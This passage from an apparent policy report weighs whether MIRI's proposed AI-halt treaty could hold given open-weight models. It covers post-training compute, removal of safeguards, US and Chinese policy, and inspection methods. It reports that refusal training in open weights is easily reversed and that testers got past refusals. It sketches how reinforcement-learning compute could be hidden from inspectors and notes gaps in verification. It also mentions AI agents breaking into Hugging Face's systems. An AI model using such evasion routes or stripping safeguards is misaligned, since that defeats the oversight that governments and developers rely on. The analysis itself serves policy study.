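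Post-training can improve a model a lot. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai announced in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". In July, AISI and CAISI had found GLM-5.2 weaker than Kimi K3 at cyberattacks. By October, Barry ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on Epoch's cyber index, though he used different tests. Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Whether the treaty would have blocked this training depends on how much computing Z.ai used, which can't be determined from its description of the method.

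In Epoch's index, GLM-4.6, from September 2025, and GLM-4.7, from December, have the same estimated training computation of 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but they score 141.4 and 144.6. The difference is 40 percent of the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. It might come mostly from better post-training, but it might also be partly noise, because the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The computing estimates are also too rough to reveal an extra 10²³ FLOP.

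Officials would also have trouble counting the computation used in post-training. Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers to a problem and training then strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. If a developer used the whole cap for training and generated ten tokens for every one it trained on, the generation would take another 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing the total to more than four times the cap.

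The treaty's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, so officials would probably count both generating answers and training on them when the two happen together. But a developer could generate the answers first, in what looks like ordinary use of an old model, and train on the best ones weeks later. An inspector would have to know what the earlier answers were for.

Scher and colleagues see early signs, starting with OpenAI's first reasoning models, that AI may come to depend less on large training runs. This is one reason they want countries to act soon. They wrote this more than a year ago, and GLM-5.3, released since then, is the kind of development they were worried about.

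### Whether safeguards survive a release

If a model's protections survived modification, developers could publish it without giving everyone its dangerous abilities. The evidence from 2026 is mostly discouraging. AISI confirms, as MIRI told NTIA in 2024, that people with the weights can often easily reverse a model's refusal training and that the developer can no longer monitor what they do.

Evaluators hardly needed to modify the open models. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past the refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in AISI's joint tests with CAISI. These results reflect how little protection the developers built in more than how much is possible. Comparisons with American models also need care, because CAISI tested those models with their external safeguards switched off to measure their full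 ability. The public versions have these safeguards switched on, and the companies can strengthen them at any time.

Developers can still respond to danger before a release. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. By mid-October, two months after the announcement, Epoch was listing the model as open-weight. A delay gives defenders some time, but it protects users permanently only if the safeguards last.

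Defenders also use open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, considers this overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

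AISI still thinks developers could meaningfully reduce the risk by combining several measures in training, auditing and access, though none guarantees safety. Even if safeguards lasted, MIRI's plan would need them to block help with AI research as well as weapons, and a model that refused to help with AI research would be useless for much ordinary programming. Safeguards could therefore make open models less dangerous to the public without making computing limits easier to enforce.

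### Results that would favour each side

Researchers could test the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP by using that much compute to improve a strong open model with methods that are already public, then measuring how much better it gets at AI research. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, this would take about 28,000 hours on a single H100 and cost less than $100,000 at two or three dollars an hour. A small improvement would support MIRI's claim that its treaty could work although large models are already public. It would also weaken the case against releasing more models of similar strength, because people could do little with them beyond what they do today.

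A large gain would strengthen MIRI's argument that releases can defeat a halt, but it would also mean that past releases had already done some of the damage. Defenders of open weights could then say that computing limits come too late and that governments should focus on resilience. MIRI could answer that the earlier damage is a reason to stop the next, stronger release.

The restrictions on distillation and chips are a natural experiment on how much catch-up progress depends on the leading developers. If Chinese models fall nine months behind and stay there, much of that progress probably depends on access to stronger models and large amounts of computing. A halt would then slow it, and the cap on computing might hold for many years. If the lag stays at two or three months despite the restrictions, developers can evidently make rapid progress on their own. The treaty would then depend much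 more on its ban on research, which is harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

The rate of progress at a fixed, modest scale matters even more for the treaty. Researchers could train a new model with 10²⁴ FLOP every year, using no data from stronger models, and measure how quickly the results improve. If progress were threefold a year or less, governments could wait several years between changes to the thresholds. If it were close to 60-fold, they would have to lower the thresholds every few months and would soon be monitoring home computers.

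## Whether states could agree to the halt and check it

A halt on MIRI's terms would require the United States and China to stop work that both governments promote, and to check on each other for years. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but none of the year's reported agreements between them limits training or mentions open weights. The most important new policy on weights was China's unilateral proposal in October to require licences for exporting them.

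### American and Chinese policy on open models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish open models but left the decision to them. Later policy has mostly followed it. In June 2026 Trump signed an order giving the government access to certain models during the 30 days before their release, and in August the White House showed companies its plan for voluntary tests. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that open models would be exempt. Xinhua, China's state news agency, summarized American press reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). It said the government would ask only for closed American models with leading cyber abilities, but might test open ones later if they improved sharply. Stan pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*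 (2026) that a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security also omits open-weight AI.

In 2024, MIRI asked NTIA for almost the opposite of this exemption, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. The exemption probably does little harm while American open models are weaker than closed ones. If an open model matched the best closed ones, officials might not learn that it had a dangerous ability until after people had downloaded it.

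American officials worry more about Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors, but no general ban. According to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, the administration was considering in November whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, hoping to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing. These measures affect whose models Americans use, but they would not reduce the number of capable models that anyone can download.

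Chinese developers have commercial reasons to release their model weights. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open release brings them attention, investment and staff. They also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models, so it helps if customers run the models themselves. The Chinese government benefits too, because open models put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut expensive American services.

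In July 2026 Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness" and, in the same speech, asked for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two aims. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead it to restrict open models, since the government already watches the Chinese internet closely, but thought that cyberattacks might. The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that officials had by then discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

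### China's draft licence for weights

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, had at least two trillion weights, or ranked among the world's ten best on some public measure. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the training threshold, and the most any had used was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four of the Chinese models released by then, including Kimi K3, had more than two trillion weights. The ranking condition could cover many others, since the draft doesn't specify which rankings count.

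It is unclear what counts as exporting a file that anyone can download. Companies must already register planned exports of the listed technologies, and the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. China's commerce ministry calls the controls limited. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and company servers. Thorbecke, in the opinion article *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as showing that Beijing could close its models if it wished.

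The draft also proposes to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Some companies have already become more careful. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights. A month earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

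MIRI's treaty caps training but has no clear rule against publishing a strong model that a company trained earlier and kept private. The Chinese draft would not limit training, but it would require a licence before such a model left the country. If the United States adopted a similar licence, the two governments could close much of this gap without changing the treaty's other articles. But licensing only helps if officials refuse licences for dangerous models, and Beijing might approve a release to gain influence or profit.

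The draft also shows a risk in announcing restrictions early. It exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk notes gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. Negotiations over a halt could have the same effect on a larger scale, because developers would know they were about to lose the chance to train anything better. Governments could reduce this risk by restricting the release of the strongest private models before negotiating the rest.

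### Countries and companies that build on open models

Countries without a leading AI developer often build on other developers' weights. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it appeared in March 2026, is based on DeepSeek-V3 and received government money. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that another publicly funded Japanese model and Singapore's Sea-Lion are based on Qwen. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Xi Jinping has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

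American companies rely on these models too. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, the coding tool Cursor built a model on a version of Kimi, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. According to NDTV, the main reason is that the models are cheaper than those of OpenAI or Anthropic and work well enough.

MIRI's treaty would let all these users keep the models they have. They would lose the steady supply of better ones, and they could not easily replace it themselves. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computing as the treaty would allow for a new model, so Japan could not train an equivalent from scratch with 2024 methods. Japanese developers could still adapt DeepSeek-V3 to Japanese, within the cap on post-training. The November version of the treaty would give Japan no vote on these limits unless the United States and China invited it onto the council.

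These countries already depend on others, because a developer in Hangzhou or a ministry in Beijing can end the supply of open models. A halt might therefore be more acceptable to them if it came with guaranteed access to computing power and to the models that companies keep on their servers. Without such guarantees, they would give up their cheapest route to better AI to reduce a danger they did little to create.

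### What a halt would cost each side

The United States would mainly give up its lead. Finke (2026) estimates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. American companies also have far more chips, but a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would make most of that advantage useless for training. China's largest known training runs used about 20 times as much compute as the cap would allow. xAI's Grok 4 may have used 500 times as much, according to a speculative estimate by Epoch AI.

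The treaty would also change American chip policy, because it would normally allow members to sell each other chips for monitored data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). To join the treaty, an American president would have to agree to end the AI race and also relax the controls meant to win it.

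China would give up the chance to catch up. Its chip factories would come under foreign monitoring just as it was trying to become independent of Western suppliers, and the treaty would restrict research on better chips. China would also lose much of the benefit of openness. Existing Chinese models would remain available but would gradually lose their appeal if no better ones followed, and Chinese companies could no longer publish improvements in training methods.

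An added limit on releasing weights would affect China more than the United States, because leading Chinese developers publish their models and leading American developers mostly don't. The training cap would hurt American companies more. Negotiators could therefore trade one concession for the other, but it's hard to say whether America's lead in computing and China's strategy for winning users abroad would be a fair exchange. A deal would be easier if both governments thought that continuing AI development was dangerous for themselves.

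### The talks of 2026

Calls for restraint grew during the year. Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in January, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. By September, prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks asking for stricter regulation, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

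Trump and Xi met in Washington that month and agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting would take place by November. The American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and neither government was announcing talks about ASI in MIRI's sense. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, but China called it an AI dialogue in its statement.

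Bessent set out the aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to keep the technology subject to human judgment, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's account, Xi also told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

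On the same day, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let anything stifle it. The dispute over chips also remained unresolved. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

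These results resemble the early steps of the gradual route that Scher and colleagues sketched, which starts with better communication and only later moves to limits on training. A channel for incidents could build trust and would help in an emergency. But it doesn't commit either government to stop anything, and Trump's speech suggests he would reject a halt if China offered one, so the talks aren't evidence that a treaty is close.

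The planned exchange on testing comes closest to addressing open weights. Scher and colleagues had suggested that the United States and China agree on standards for releasing weights, starting with standards on biological and similar weapons. Officials could discuss these in the new dialogue without first agreeing on superintelligence. China's draft licence gives them a text to discuss, although its purpose is to protect Chinese technology and state security.

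### What inspectors could check

Even governments willing to halt would need evidence that others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is an early catalogue of methods for locating chips, checking that a known data centre is not doing a large training run, and checking that a tested model is the one its owner uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could combine such methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) addresses the harder problem of checking a ban on research.

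The three papers do not rate every task on a common scale, so the last column here is an inference from their findings.

| What governments want to check | Main methods | Likely confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large declared clusters are | Inspections, cameras, tracking of new chips | Fairly high if countries admit inspectors |
| Whether a known data centre is doing a large training run | Slower connections between chips, repeating part of the declared work | Moderate with physical access; remote checks need more development |
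| Whether known AI companies obey limits on research | Resident auditors, review of computer code, interviews | Moderate |
| Whether anyone is doing prohibited research in secret | Whistleblowers, intelligence agencies | Uncertain |
| What people do with downloaded models on a few chips | No method that covers all such chips | Very low |

Scher and Thiergart say that counting chips in person could begin immediately. A less intrusive alternative is to work out roughly where a chip is by sending it signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer limits how far away the chip can be, but this method needs better protection against tampering. To prevent hidden training, inspectors could slow the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. This would require only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see a company's code.

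Another method adds a secure processor to each AI chip to record or restrict what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They believe governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, but this would require strong political will and physical access because most of the technical methods need years of work.

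Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a literature review and 18 interviews with experts. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use devices attached to the chips or sensors nearby. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start using those three with little preparation, but it's uncertain how much they would reveal. If all six worked, a cheat would have to defeat each one. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so its hopeful conclusion applies to the training cap, not to downloaded models on small clusters.

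Research is harder to check because it needs less equipment. Scher cites a study of the improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had made around half of those improvements with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works at a large scale still takes many chips, so inspectors have a better chance of noticing those tests.

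Scher lists 28 mechanisms. Eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves, five target the use of monitored chips, and three target the spread of dangerous models, methods and data. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the most useful against secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared companies, he prefers automated checks, in which an AI system reads their code and reports only possible violations to inspectors.

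A ban could also deter people from doing frontier research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and lost investment would reduce such research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. He remains uncertain how easily countries could verify the restrictions. The treaty needs more certainty than that, because limits on chips alone would gradually become less effective if research continued.

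Scher also writes that once AI systems can do AI research, people would need only unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model to automate prohibited work. He therefore includes "regulations and international norms around releasing model weights" among the ways to keep such models from spreading, along with better security and company policies. The draft treaty's articles contain no such rule. However, one of his 28 mechanisms is to test models for unexplained improvements, which would show that somebody had exceeded the limits on training or research. Open release makes this easier because inspectors can test a published model without asking its owner for access.

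### How a halt would end

Governments may be more willing to accept a halt if they know how it would end. Finke compared arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most set out how a country can leave or how long the treaty lasts. The START nuclear treaty, for instance, ran for 15 years and let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

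Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much freedom they leave to each country, and whether earlier treaties used something similar. These aims conflict. Everyone can see when a fixed term has expired, but its expiry is weak evidence that AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is much better evidence, but experts may disagree about whether there has been enough.

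Finke's solution is to impose the limit first and decide later how to relax it. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outside country began to catch up.

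MIRI would probably find Finke's proposal too weak. Its own treaty has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, so the halt continues if the two governments disagree about safety. Under Finke's proposal, the same disagreement could end the halt. Governments that are unsure about the danger might join his version sooner because it commits them to less, but Finke acknowledges that developers might use a fixed term to prepare for a new race.

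Open weights make the conditions harder to write. Finke describes one possible test of protection against misuse, in which paid testers spend a set time trying to get harmful answers from a model. Passing would be some evidence that a model on a company's servers is protected, but it would mean little for a model with published weights, because users could retrain it to remove the protection. An agreement could therefore allow stronger closed models before it allowed stronger open ones.

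### A halt without every country

A common objection to MIRI's treaty is that a country outside it could build superintelligence while the members waited. MIRI replies that a coalition can succeed without every country as long as it includes the countries that have most of the chips and those that make them. Members would offer other countries access to shared computing and help with the costs of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could ban imports of their AI services. The treaty would also bar members' citizens and companies from helping with prohibited research anywhere, so a laboratory could not evade the halt just by moving abroad.

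MIRI relies above all on the narrow supply chain for chips. It points to TSMC, ASML and the three companies that dominate the market for AI chip memory. As existing chips wore out, the stock outside the coalition would shrink. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a country with 1,000 H100s more than three years, and one with 10,000 about four months. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with many chips join.

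MIRI does not mention published weights in its reply. It acknowledges that a non-member might develop a more capable model than any available inside the coalition, which would make inference more dangerous, but does not consider what would happen if the non-member put that model on the internet. An import ban can stop a foreign company from selling a service, but it is much less effective against a file, which people can copy from one another after a single download. The rules against assisting prohibited research would not clearly apply, since downloading a finished model is not research.

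The coalition would still offer substantial protection, because a country has to train a strong model before it can publish one, and few countries could do so without new chips. Most leading developers of open models are also Chinese or American, so they would be inside the coalition from the start. The remaining danger comes mainly from strong models that already exist when the halt begins. If a company in a non-member country had trained one or obtained a copy, it could publish the weights without the chips that the coalition controls. Members could threaten sanctions or force beforehand, but they could not recover the copies once the weights were published.

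Members could require other countries to follow a common rule on releasing model weights, as well as the limits on training, in order to use members' computing power. Countries that wanted access would then have a reason to keep dangerous weights private. The rule would work best if the United States and China had already applied it to their own companies, since a non-member has little reason to withhold a model when similarly capable ones are public.
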